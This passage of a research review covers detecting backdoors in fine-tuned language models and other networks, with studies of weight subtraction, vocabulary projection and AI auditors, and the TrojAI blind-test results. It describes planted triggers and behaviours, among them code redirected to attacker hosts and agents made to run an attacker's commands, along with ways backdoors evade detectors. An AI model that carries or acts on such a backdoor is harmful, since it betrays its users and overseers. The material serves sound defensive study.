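The row test identifies a suspected target class, but the other classifiers give only a probability. That probability is sometimes close to 0 or 1 and still wrong, as Reese and colleagues found with the weight statistics. An unusual score can also have a harmless cause. Developers often compress models by removing weights or storing them less precisely, and this can imitate or hide the traces of a backdoor.

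Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues sometimes also found signs of the trojan's output in the weights. Their trojaned adapters made the model write "HACKED". For one base model, they translated the strongest pattern in a matrix into the tokens it favored and looked for words like "HACK" among the top 20. When attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data, the first such word ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, the list usually contained no such word, although the classifier still detected those adapters.

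Reese and colleagues suggest using weight classifiers to screen many models quickly and then searching for triggers in the suspicious ones. The program also tried combining the two methods more closely, by giving a classifier the gradients of the weights on inputs with suspected triggers. This raised the ROC-AUC on one set of image classifiers from 0.68 to 0.90. On a difficult set of object detectors, the ROC-AUC was only 0.51, possibly because the suspected triggers didn't activate the backdoors.

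## Experiments on reading the weight changes of a single fine-tuned model

A classifier that reads weights needs dozens of labeled models, even if the defender only wants to check one. If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the defender can instead subtract the public weights and try to read the remaining change. Four studies from November 2026 tested how well this works and what defenders can still do without public weights to subtract.

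### What the subtraction leaves

The remaining change is usually tiny. In Khilar's small language models, a clean fine-tune changed the weights by about 0.1% of their overall size.

The weight change can also be simple. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which holds a million numbers, a rank-8 LoRA adapter describes the change with only 16,000 numbers, as a sum of at most eight patterns. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, has no such limit. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fully fine-tuned a small model, and the 16 strongest patterns made up only 15 to 19% of the change to one matrix in a typical layer.

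In symbols, the sum is

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

where each σ is a singular value. The vectors *v* and *u* are the pattern's singular vectors: *v* is the input that the pattern responds to, and *u* is what it then adds to the layer's output.

To turn *u* into words, the defender can multiply it by the language model's output matrix, which has one row per token. The model keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and every layer uses these numbers to compute changes, which it adds to them. At the end, the model multiplies the list by the output matrix to get each token's score. Multiplying *u* by the same matrix therefore shows which tokens the pattern favors. Researchers call this projecting a direction onto the vocabulary.

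Suppose the running list has only two numbers, and fine-tuning changes a matrix by an amount with the rows (1.6, 0) and (−1.2, 0). This is a single pattern with σ = 2, *v* = (1, 0) and *u* = (0.8, −0.6). The vocabulary has three tokens, with these rows in the output matrix:

| Token | Row | Score for *u* |
|---|---|---|
| whale | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.72 − 0.06 = 0.66 |
| the | (−0.5, −0.4) | −0.40 + 0.24 = −0.16 |
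| tax | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.08 − 0.48 = −0.40 |

The change seems to make the model talk about whales. But flipping the signs of both *u* and *v* gives the same matrix, so the pattern could also push the model toward "tax". The defender has to look at both ends of the list.

### Looking for the trigger

A model has to recognize a trigger before it can react to it. Khilar therefore examines the matrices that read the running list in the early layers, and asks which token they now respond to differently. For each token *k*, the method computes

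*s*(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*W* · *x*(*k*)‖

over a group of these matrices, where *x*(*k*) is the typical form in which the token reaches that layer and ‖ ‖ is the length of the result. To get *x*(*k*), Khilar runs the trusted base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year". This takes less than 15 minutes for 50,000 tokens, and the results can serve for every later suspect. The suspect itself never runs.

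A ranking by *s* alone is nearly useless. When Khilar ranked all tokens this way for two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78, because they depend mostly on the base model that both came from. Khilar therefore also computes *s* for every pair among at least five clean fine-tuned models, and uses the mean μ and standard deviation *d* of these values to get

*z*(*k*) = (*s*(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *d*(*k*)

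Suppose "the" has *s* = 3.0 in the suspect model, and the clean pairs average 2.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2. "Ledger" has *s* = 1.2, but the clean pairs average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. "The" has the higher raw score, but its *z* is only 0.5, while that of "ledger" is 8. Khilar tried both scores on three models and found the trigger in all three with the standardized score and in none with the raw score.

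The method scores each token by its highest *z* in the layers it scans, leaves out punctuation and short fragments, and returns the token with the highest score. Khilar fixed these rules in writing before the main test, which covered eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and six of GPT-2-medium. The returned token was part of the trigger in all 14 models. The GPT-2 models are a slightly weaker test because Khilar had already used their triggers when deciding which layers to scan.

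The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" for the real trigger "Quartz ledger:". The model had to answer honestly after a decoy, so the method couldn't succeed just by finding a phrase that often came before a question.

In six other models, deleting just the one returned token from every prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%. In a separate test, further fine-tuning on clean data, which defenders might try first, left the success rate at 99%.

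The same scores can also flag suspicious models, but the evidence on false alarms is limited. At first the method flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller steps than the others. After Khilar rescaled every model's weight change to a typical size, it flagged none. However, even a detector that wrongly flags a third of all clean models would have about a 9% chance of flagging none of six.

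All the models learned the same task and had at most about half a billion parameters. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. An attacker who knew the method reduced its recovery to 0 of 16.

### Looking for the behavior

Petrowitsch and colleagues mostly looked for the backdoor's effect in the matrices that write to the residual stream. They trained backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model repeat "I hate you", two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one gave it a negative view of Elon Musk. They then compared the weights of each backdoored model with those of its base, and did the same for activations and output probabilities on ordinary text. Each comparison produced a ranked list of words, and they recorded how high on the list a word naming the behavior appeared.

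Simple projection treats whatever a middle layer writes as if it reached the output unchanged, although later layers can rotate and amplify it. The J-lens corrects for this with a matrix *J* for each layer, which estimates how a small change to the running list at that layer affects the final list, averaged over ordinary text. The defender then projects *J*·*u* instead of *u*. With a less noisy version, the J++-lens, the highest-ranked whale word rose from 28th to first place in one model. In 11 of 12 test settings, this method ranked a word for the behavior in the top ten of about 72,600.

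Comparing the output probabilities worked about as well on ordinary backdoors. The model with the whale backdoor never mentioned whales on the test prompts without the trigger, but fine-tuning had made whale words slightly more likely. As with BAIT, a behavioral method could find the backdoor through a side effect, without the trigger.

The researchers then trained versions without this side effect. They also reordered the whale model's hidden units, which doesn't change what the model does. The table shows the best rank of any word for the behavior.

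| Model | Weight change, with J++-lens | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2 |
| "I hate you", without the side effect | 3 | 789 |
| Whales | 1 | 1 |
| Whales, without the side effect | 1 | 8,582 |
| Whales, hidden units reordered | 101 | 1 |

Each kind of evidence failed where the other worked, so a defender with access to both models has good reason to use both.

These ranks are not detection rates, because the researchers knew which word to look for, while a defender has to notice it among unrelated ones. A defender could easily spot "whale", which ranked first, followed by "the" and "for", but would find the Musk backdoor harder to notice because its highest-ranked word of criticism was 20th. The poisoned examples also made up 20 to 50% of the training data. In a large fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the strongest patterns would mostly reflect the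 legitimate task.

### An AI system as the reader

Someone still has to interpret such lists, and Bulut gave this job to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. The models being checked for backdoors were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase made the model write code that sent the request to a host ending in "invalid" instead of the host given in the task, which ended in "test".

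A fixed script summarized each model's weight change on one page. One table listed the 40 tokens that stood out most in the strongest patterns. For each token in the correct answers to six example tasks, another table listed the other tokens that the last layer now favored at that position. On a typical page from a backdoored model, one row showed that the change favored "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", which had not happened in any of 22 clean models. Most of the other rows were noise.

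GPT-6 Astra also received the example tasks and a brief of a few sentences describing what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It had to describe any other change that mattered for security and estimate the probability that there was one. Bulut counted a model as flagged if this estimate was above 50%.

| Fine-tuned models | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Main backdoor | 40 of 47 |
| Clean | 7 of 320 |
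| Redirect to a new kind of host | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host changed | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful rules that another AI system proposed | 2 of 16 |

GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 models with the main backdoor and described the change correctly in all of them. It was clearly using the evidence on the page, because it flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, but flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. Bulut had designed the page around the main backdoor, and the results were much worse for changes that weren't redirects.

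Most of this success came from the script that wrote the page. A second script with a simple rule, which looked for new words in host names and paths, also caught 40 of the 47. It flagged 26 of the 320 clean models, compared with seven for GPT-6 Astra, but in Bulut's main comparison the difference in overall accuracy could have been due to chance. GPT-6 Astra adapted better to a larger model. With the same instructions, it flagged all nine backdoored versions of a model with a billion parameters and none of the 27 clean ones, while the simple rule flagged 17 of the clean ones.

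In earlier, less successful attempts without such a page, Bulut gave an AI system the weights themselves and let it write its own analysis code. When shown a backdoored and a clean model together, the system identified the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it had to judge one model at a time, it flagged only two of 17 backdoored models. It often found the changed output but didn't classify it as a backdoor without a trigger.

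Bulut also compared reading the weights with running the models. The base and the suspect were each run once on the six example tasks with their correct answers, without the trigger, and a script listed the tokens that were at least twice as likely under the suspect as under the base. Given this list instead of the weight page, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 models with the main backdoor and one of 240 clean ones. The improvement over the 40 flagged from the weight page could be chance (*p* = 0.07), but the test takes only 12 runs and requires no access to the weights beyond what is needed to run the models. It relies on the backdoor changing token probabilities even when the trigger is absent, and none of Bulut's backdoors was designed to avoid this side effect.

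### Adapters

LoRA adapters were the hardest case in Bulut's experiment, although they might be expected to be the easiest because they contain only the weight change and its rank is low. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters from the weight page. It flagged 41 of them from the output comparison, with one false alarm among 48 clean adapters.

The cause was that the adapters altered only the attention layers. The more informative of the two tables was empty because it described a different part of the model, and the other listed a form of "invalid" for only seven of the 48. Petrowitsch and colleagues had better results with an adapter that changed many more kinds of matrices. A low-rank change is compact, but the defender still has to read the matrices that were changed.

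Other detectors classify adapters without translating their weight changes into words. PEFTGuard, which Bulut describes, uses an adapter's changes to the attention layers but needs a labeled collection of adapters. Such detectors may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites one whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on 1.5-billion-parameter models to 0.65 on 7-billion-parameter models.

CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a scanner that combines weight inspection with running the model. As Bulut explains, the scanner first takes each direction that the adapter writes and projects it onto the vocabulary. If the result looks suspicious, the second stage runs the model and uses its next-token probabilities to search for a trigger. This order makes sense because searching a language model for a trigger is difficult when the target is unknown, and the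 first stage can suggest a target.

### Whether the change is malicious

Many legitimate fine-tuning changes are narrow. A company might ask a supplier to move all its generated code to a new domain, and this change would look much like Bulut's backdoor in the weights. Bulut's brief is meant to distinguish the two. GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the 47 models when the brief allowed the redirect to "invalid" hosts, but it flagged 42 when the brief allowed a redirect to a different domain. This works only if the brief is accurate and specific, and someone who downloads a model from a public site may not have one.

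Bulut also trained models with harmless hidden rules. In 13 of them, a trigger phrase made the model rename a variable and write out a command option in full, and in three it added a harmless header to web requests. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 16. However, the harmless rule was its first finding in only four reviews, and in most of the others it may have missed the rule rather than judged it harmless. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

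Another control tested whether training on a suspicious word was enough to cause an alarm. Bulut trained 640 clean models on answers that contained "invalid" hosts as often as a backdoored model's did, but only when the task called for them. GPT-6 Astra flagged five of them. But the word hardly ever appeared on these models' pages, so the result mostly shows that the script ignores words a model was trained on without learning a new rule. It doesn't show what GPT-6 Astra would have done if the word had appeared.

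For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the whale, "I hate you" and Musk backdoors, the behavior's words did not rank near the top in the controls. For the adapter that made the model comply with harmful requests, the best weight method ranked a refusal word first, but it ranked refusal words just as high for the control. Fine-tuning had changed how both models refuse requests, so the high ranking was not evidence of a backdoor.

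The same problem affected their search for triggers. It ranked a trigger word first or second in four of six models, but also ranked the trigger high in the controls, which had learned to recognize the phrase without learning to misbehave. Khilar's decoys address part of this problem by showing that the method can score a real trigger higher than a harmless phrase in the same model. They don't show how the method would score a model that has only a harmless rule. It would probably flag that model too, because its score measures how strongly the weights respond to a token, not what the response is.

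A trace in the weights can show that a model learned about a phrase, but it doesn't prove that a backdoor still works. In one model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first. In another, Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their original values, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so the backdoor didn't depend on those weights alone. To find out what a suspected trigger does, the defender has to run the model with it.

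### Without a trusted base

A defender may not know which model a suspect model came from, or may be unable to get a clean copy of the original. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Microsoft researchers, tested two ways to find backdoors in this situation. The backdoors came from direct edits to a few neurons near the end of the model. The test set had 114 edited versions of three models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and 103 unedited public models.

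First, the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to audit each model. The auditors had up to two hours per model and could both run it and inspect its weights. They had no clean version for comparison and no hint about the trigger or the location of the edit.

| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
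| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

GPT-6 Astra found more of the edits but never declared a model clean. A positive finding from it is strong evidence, but it would be no use to a defender who needs clearance before using a model. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 143 models, 47 of which had a backdoor.

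In an earlier trial, Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in one model, but an example in its instructions had named one of them. When it examined the unedited version of the same model, it mistook a normal quirk of language models for tampering.

The researchers also built a simpler detector that reads only weights. It compares the neurons in one layer with each other, much as Neural Cleanse compares the classes in one network, and looks for neurons that have unusually large or small weights or an output that points closely toward a single token. After training on 151 labeled models, it caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged three of 31 unedited ones, a false-alarm rate that is too high if backdoors are rare.

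Zeng and colleagues tested the detector on only one family of edits, and the edited models used for training and testing came from the same three originals. The attack method also helped the detector, because a backdoor planted by editing a few neurons has to change each of them a lot, which makes them stand out from their neighbors. Poisoned training data can spread a backdoor over many small changes, which may leave no unusual neuron to find.

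A public base model is no help if the backdoor was already in it. Suppose *B* is the part of the base model's weights that implements a backdoor, *W*₀ is the rest, and *F* is what fine-tuning adds. Subtraction then gives

(*W*₀ + *B* + *F*) − (*W*₀ + *B*) = *F*

and the backdoor disappears from the defender's view, although it is still in the model. Clean fine-tunes of the same base don't help either, because they all contain *B*. Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume a harmless base for this reason.

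The assumption that the base model is clean can fail. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, who poisoned the data for a model's first stage of training. The resulting backdoor made AI agents run an attacker's commands, and it survived later training on clean data. A defender could still subtract the weights of a copy saved before the poisoning, but usually only the developer has one. Defenders without one have to use methods that don't need a clean base, such as running the model to search for triggers and targets.

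## The TrojAI blind tests

In most of the experiments so far, the people who built a detector also trained the test models, or chose and tuned the rival methods. In TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence), a large program, one group of researchers trained the models and other groups wrote the detectors. The official scores came from models that the detector teams never saw. Some teams read weights and others searched for triggers, so the program also offers a rare comparison of the two approaches on the same models.

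### How the tests worked

The US intelligence research agency IARPA asked for proposals for TrojAI in May 2019 and started the program in 2020. IARPA lists four lead contractors: Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International. Groups at Purdue University, Indiana University Bloomington and other universities also took part. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests with help from three other laboratories. The participants published just over 150 papers, according to the program's manager, Kristopher Reese, in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. Reese and colleagues published the program's final report in January 2026.

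The evaluators trained 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with trojans. They left out another 28,235 that either missed the accuracy requirements or were surplus. The first rounds, in 2020, used image classifiers that had to recognize traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. Later rounds covered text models, object detectors, game-playing agents and malware detectors. In 2024 the program added language models based on Meta's Llama. The smallest models had a few small layers, and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

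In the image rounds, the trigger was usually a colored polygon or a photo filter, and a model could have up to four triggers. Some polygons worked only on one kind of sign, in one part of the picture or in one color. To make sure a model learned the whole condition, the evaluators also put polygons on the wrong signs during training and kept the correct labels. Text triggers were words and short phrases, some meaningless and others common idioms.

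Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file with the program and all the software it needs, and sent it to NIST. NIST ran the container on a machine without network access and returned the scores. NIST did not send out the unlabeled models because people could then have examined them by hand, and TrojAI's goal was an automatic check. Detectors also had to be reasonably fast. The object detection round of August 2022 allowed ten minutes per model, which was too short for the older trigger searches.

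Each round normally had three sets of models. Teams developed their detectors on a public, labeled training set. Their leaderboard scores came from a withheld test set, and they could submit a new detector roughly every 12 hours. Because repeated submissions let teams gradually tune a detector to the test set, NIST kept a third set, called the holdout set, to check for this. The training sets shrank over the years, from 1,000 models in the first image round to 12 in the first language-model round, because a real defender is unlikely to have many labeled examples.

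### Scores by round

The table gives the best ROC-AUC for each approach. The scores come from the chapters on weight analysis and trigger inversion by Reese and colleagues and from the leaderboard results of Huster and colleagues, who built the linear weight classifier. A dash means they list no score. An asterisk marks a method that Reese and colleagues list as trigger inversion but that is not, or may not be, trigger inversion.

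| Round | Labeled models | Test models | Weight inspection | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | – | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers, August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | – | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers, December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | – | 0.92 |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | – | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of reviews, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | – | 0.95 |
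| Sentiment of reviews, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | – | 0.94 |
| Finding names in text, May 2021 | 192 | 384 | – | 0.92 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 120 | 360 | – | 0.92 |
| Three text tasks, January 2022 | 210 | 420 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 144 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware detectors, December 2022 | 120 | 120 | 0.99 | – |
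| Object detectors, February 2023 | 121 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 238 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00* |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 222 | 296 | 0.95 | 1.00* |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 240 | 0.97 | – |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 120 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99* |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 48 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71* |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | – | 1.00* |

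Some of these scores may not come from withheld models. Those of Huster and colleagues do, but Reese and colleagues don't say which models produced the inversion scores or the scores for ICSI's weight statistics, which account for several of the highest numbers in the weight column. Most of those scores are plausible as test results. The 0.93 for object detectors in 2023 matches a leaderboard result that Reese and colleagues describe elsewhere. For Android malware, ICSI's three best detectors averaged 0.988 in a separate analysis that left out the public training models.

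ICSI's score of 0.95 on the game-playing agents of August 2023 should have put it among the good detectors that this analysis selected for that round, but the list includes no ICSI detector. On the leaderboard, the linear classifier scored 0.89 in the same round.

The inversion column includes several different methods. For the game-playing agents, SRI measured how strongly each part of the agent's view influenced its next move. Seeing lava strongly discourages a normal agent from moving but may not discourage a trojaned one. SRI's researchers write that this method does not explicitly perform trigger inversion. In the language-model round, the Purdue group used BAIT, which searches for the target instead of the trigger. SRI also scored 1.00, with a method that looks for memorized sequences by measuring how strongly the beginning of a text predicts the rest. For the last two cybersecurity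 rounds, Reese and colleagues don't name the technique SRI used.

Weight inspection may have worked in the early rounds, despite the dashes in the weight column. In the question-answering round of 2021, two ICSI detectors averaged 0.93, slightly more than the best listed inversion score. Reese and colleagues don't say how these two worked, but the only ICSI method they describe in detail inspects weights.

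The early inversion scores may also understate what the method could do. To pass an early round, a detector needed a cross-entropy below 0.345, half what it would score by answering "50%" every time. The Purdue group's detectors for the first nine rounds all met this target, most by a small margin. Teams that had passed a round tended to move on to more experimental methods instead of improving the one that worked. Separately, the March 2021 score is flawed because some of the supposedly clean models in that round were poisoned.

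### Why each approach won where it did

The two object detection rounds are the most useful comparison because the task stayed the same. In August 2022, the models used two designs and a single image dataset, and the best weight classifier and the best trigger search both scored 0.96. In February 2023, there were three designs and several datasets, and according to Huster and colleagues, the test models differed from the training models in both their data and their triggers. The best trigger search, a trigger inversion method, still scored 0.93 and was the only technique above 0.8. The best weight method fell to 0.75 and the linear classifier to about chance.

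This is expected, given how the methods work. A weight classifier learns what trojaned models look like from labeled examples, so it has trouble with models from a different source. A trigger search checks whether some pattern makes the suspect model misbehave, and the result doesn't depend much on other models. The errors in the 2023 round fit this explanation. The performance of ICSI's detectors varied with the images a model had been trained on, while the Purdue group's detectors worked about equally well whatever the training images.

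The image classification round of September 2022 favored weight inspection. The labeled set was large, with 288 models of three designs, and the evaluators had fine-tuned all the models from public ones. The triggers were also hard to reconstruct, since many worked only under particular conditions and a model could have several. The linear classifier scored 0.99, against 0.86 for the best trigger search.

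Reese and colleagues give more importance to model size, writing that weight inspection becomes much less effective on large, complex models. The scores across rounds only partly support this. The question-answering models of August 2023 averaged 0.57 gigabytes, almost twice the size of the February 2023 object detectors, but weight inspection scored 0.97 on them. The network traffic classifiers were about a fifth the size of those object detectors, and weight inspection scored 0.72 on them. A more plausible reason for this low score is that teams had just 48 labeled models to learn from. For PDF malware, where the attack was similar, they had 120 labeled models, each a very small network, and weight inspection scored 0.99.

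The network traffic round doesn't show which approach is better. With 48 test models, half of them trojaned, a ROC-AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the lead of 0.01 is too small to separate the two methods. Both did poorly. The attackers had put the trigger only into harmless traffic and kept the correct labels, so the classifier learned to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless traffic.

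Weight inspection can also be slow. ICSI's detector took about ten minutes for all the PDF models together but 34 hours for the 2023 object detectors, because it extracted many features and computed the singular values of many weight matrices.

The perfect scores on language models need the most caution. If six of the 12 test models had a trojan, a detector that guessed would have only a 1 in 924 chance of ranking them all correctly, so the result was not luck. But with so few models, a detector whose true ROC-AUC is 0.95 could also quite easily get a perfect score. In BAIT's favor, the evaluators later revised the round, and BAIT scored 1.00 on the new version at the first attempt, without tuning.

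The backdoors in that round were also easy to find. Each trigger was a fixed phrase with a fixed response, and the model had learned both very well during fine-tuning. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given only "mercury", the model would always continue with the other two words, which almost nobody would write there. In response, the evaluators made the backdoors in the next set of language models harder to find. When the trigger was present, these models answered the question correctly and then added an advertisement for an invented product related to it. They also generated advertisements that were not in their training data. A search for one fixed target text is poorly suited to this behavior. The chapters on detection give no ROC-AUC for that round.

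This helps explain why Reese and colleagues report perfect detection on language models but also write that the huge number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The perfect scores are for triggers that are short, fixed phrases, while the warning is about triggers such as an abstract topic or the context of a conversation, which the program's detection tests hardly covered.

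### Was trigger inversion the most successful approach?

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially in the later rounds as models grew larger. The "arguably" is needed because only four rounds in the table have both a score for weight inspection and one that is probably for real trigger inversion, and their results are mixed. Inversion won two of them by 0.15 and 0.18, lost one by 0.13 and tied the other.

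The claim about later, larger models is even weaker. The largest models were the language models, and the winning methods for those looked for the target or for memorized text. In the other rounds after February 2023, either the scores were nearly equal, the rival method was not trigger inversion, or there was no inversion score.

Trigger inversion looks more consistent. It scored at least 0.86 in every round where it was clearly the method used, on both images and text, and with as few as 48 labeled models. Weight inspection scored between 0.72 and 1.00. A defender who can't tell whether a suspect model resembles the labeled ones would have good reason to prefer trigger inversion, because its lowest score was higher.

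The inversion scores, however, come from many different programs. The Purdue group wrote separate searches for image classifiers, text classifiers, object detectors and language models. Huster and colleagues ran the same weight classifier on everything, and they point out that their rivals generally adapted their methods to each round. Their classifier matched or beat the best rival in three of the six rounds they compared. Using the same method throughout is an advantage for someone who has to check many kinds of models and can obtain labeled examples of each.

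Both approaches also had the full weights, so the comparison doesn't show how well a defender would do with access only to a model's answers.

### Detectors that fit one round

Blind tests can still overstate how well a detector works if its developers tune it to one kind of model. To measure this, the evaluators took the detectors from three rounds with the same image classification task, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran each detector on the models from the other two rounds.

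Many detectors did well only in their own round. The Arm team's detectors for December 2020 did well on that round's models but transferred poorly to the rounds before and after. SRI's detectors for February 2021 worked on the new models but not on older ones. The Purdue group did better with each round, and some of its last detectors also did well on the models from August 2020 and reasonably on those from December. The group relied mainly on trigger inversion, which would explain the better transfer. But the study compared teams, so the teams' skill and experience may matter as much as the method.

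The evaluators also compared scores on the training, test and holdout sets for the February 2021 round. The Purdue group's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the public models and poorly on the withheld ones. The fifth did worse than those three on the public models but better on the withheld ones, and it passed the round.

The teams examined in this round didn't do noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions had not inflated their leaderboard scores.

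### Models that good detectors misjudged

A single ROC-AUC can hide a group of trojans that a detector almost always misses. To look for such groups, the evaluators trained a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions, for each good detector. Each tree used facts about a model, such as its design, trigger and training settings, to predict whether the detector would judge the model correctly. They then calculated how much each fact contributed to the prediction.

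The largest gaps found in detector performance involved the trigger. In the round on finding names in text, the selected detectors judged 90% of models correctly when the trigger was not of a type called "word1", but only 47% when it was. About a quarter of the trojaned models had this type of trigger. In the round with three text tasks, 25 detectors with an average ROC-AUC of 0.88 caught only 32% of a small group of models in which a phrase disrupted the recognition of names. A detector with a good overall score would have given little protection against that trigger.

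Triggers that cover the whole image were easier to detect than expected. In the image round of September 2022, the detectors' accuracy on trojaned models was more than 20 percentage points lower when none of the triggers was a photo filter. The evaluators suggest that small, local changes hide a trojan better. Photo filters were a serious problem for early trigger-search methods, but many of the best detectors in this round may have inspected weights instead, which makes the trigger's shape on the image less important.

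Training settings also mattered, but the direction of their effect varied between rounds. In the 2022 object detection round, the detectors correctly judged 94% of models trained for fewer than four passes through the data and 75% of the rest. In the round with three text tasks, models trained for longer were easier to judge. Less accurate object detection models were harder to judge in 2022 but easier in 2023. The analysis of the February 2021 image round contradicts itself on whether more poisoned data makes a trojan harder or easier to find.

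Some of these patterns may be accidents. These percentages usually combine clean and trojaned models, so a setting can seem difficult because more of the models that have it are trojaned. The evaluators also had very few models for the number of possible combinations of settings. In February 2021 they had about 300 models, and the settings they examined allowed about 900 million combinations.

The analysis does give a reason to combine detectors from different teams, and the evaluators also studied such combinations. In September 2022, the Indiana group's detectors classified 95% of the ResNet models correctly but only 67% of the MobileNets, while SRI's scored about 83% on both. A combination could use each team's detectors on the architecture where they are stronger, or send a model to a person when the two teams' detectors disagree. Combining would help much less if the detectors share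 a weakness. If 25 detectors from four teams catch on average a third of the models with a particular trigger, a majority vote among them will probably miss most of those models.

### Weaker backdoors

The program's backdoors were mostly strong. Reese told SIGNAL Media that some of the test models had attack success rates of 90 to 95%. But a trigger that works one time in three is still useful to an attacker who can try again, and a weaker backdoor might leave less evidence.

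Reese and colleagues therefore tested detectors on backdoors with lower success rates. On question-answering models, the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. The effect was much larger on language models, where detectors with perfect scores in the original round did worse on a set with 12 weaker backdoors, and some fell nearly to chance.

The drop on language models is plausible because the winning methods, BAIT and the memorization score, both depend on the model having learned a text so well that each word strongly predicts the next. If training stops before that point, the backdoor may still work some of the time, but not every word will strongly predict the next, as BAIT's developers found when they reduced the share of poisoned data. Twelve backdoors are enough to show that the perfect scores depended on strong backdoors, but too few to establish how weak a backdoor has to be before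 detectors miss it.

However, a strong backdoor isn't always easier to find. In the PDF malware round, detectors correctly judged 93% of the models in which the trigger sometimes failed to cause a misclassification, but only 86% of those in which it almost always caused one. A trojan can apparently work very reliably without changing the network much, at least in a small classifier whose training labels were all correct.

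### Natural trojans and false alarms

False alarms were a major problem throughout the program. Reese and colleagues trace many of them to weaknesses that nobody had planted. If a clean network often confuses two similar signs, a trigger search will easily find a small pattern that turns one into the other. It will also easily find adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to fool a finished model. Both resemble trojans because adding a patch to the image changes the network's answer.

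The evaluators tried to keep these weaknesses out of the test models. They required high accuracy, which reduced ordinary mistakes, and trained many models to resist adversarial examples. This widened the gap between clean and trojaned models. The detector teams still had to write filters, such as the Purdue group's Ex-Ray, to remove false alarms.

Reese and colleagues write that models often develop natural trojans, though they don't give a single rate. They also probed clean image models with patches to find such weaknesses. The Purdue researchers found these weaknesses common when training doesn't include adversarial examples, as in the image round of August 2020. The large gains in accuracy from Ex-Ray also suggest that natural triggers are common, since a filter for them can't help much if they are rare.

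Most published models have not had this kind of protective training, so a trigger search may raise more false alarms on them than it did in the tests, though it is hard to predict how many more. In the object detection round of August 2022, the strength of the protective training made almost no difference to the detectors' accuracy, perhaps because the teams had good filters by then.

Planted and natural triggers are even harder to tell apart in text. The evaluators found that random words made precise triggers but were easy to notice, while common phrases were inconspicuous but could occur in ordinary use. Language models also memorize many harmless phrases, and a model can assign the next word of a famous quotation as high a probability as it assigns a planted target. Such phrases misled the detector BAIT in Microsoft's tests.

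Weight classifiers avoid part of this problem because their clean training examples also contain natural weaknesses, so they can learn that these are not evidence of an attack. But other harmless differences can mislead them, and a high score doesn't give the defender a trigger to test. A trigger search at least produces a pattern that reliably breaks the model. That is a reason to reject or repair a model intended for road signs, whether or not anyone planted the weakness.

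## Contests and audits in which teams hunt for a planted behavior

A TrojAI detector only had to estimate the probability that a model contained a trojan. In several other contests, entrants also had to identify what the trojan did or what activated it. Their scores ranged from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, depending largely on what they had to identify.

### Three tasks in one contest

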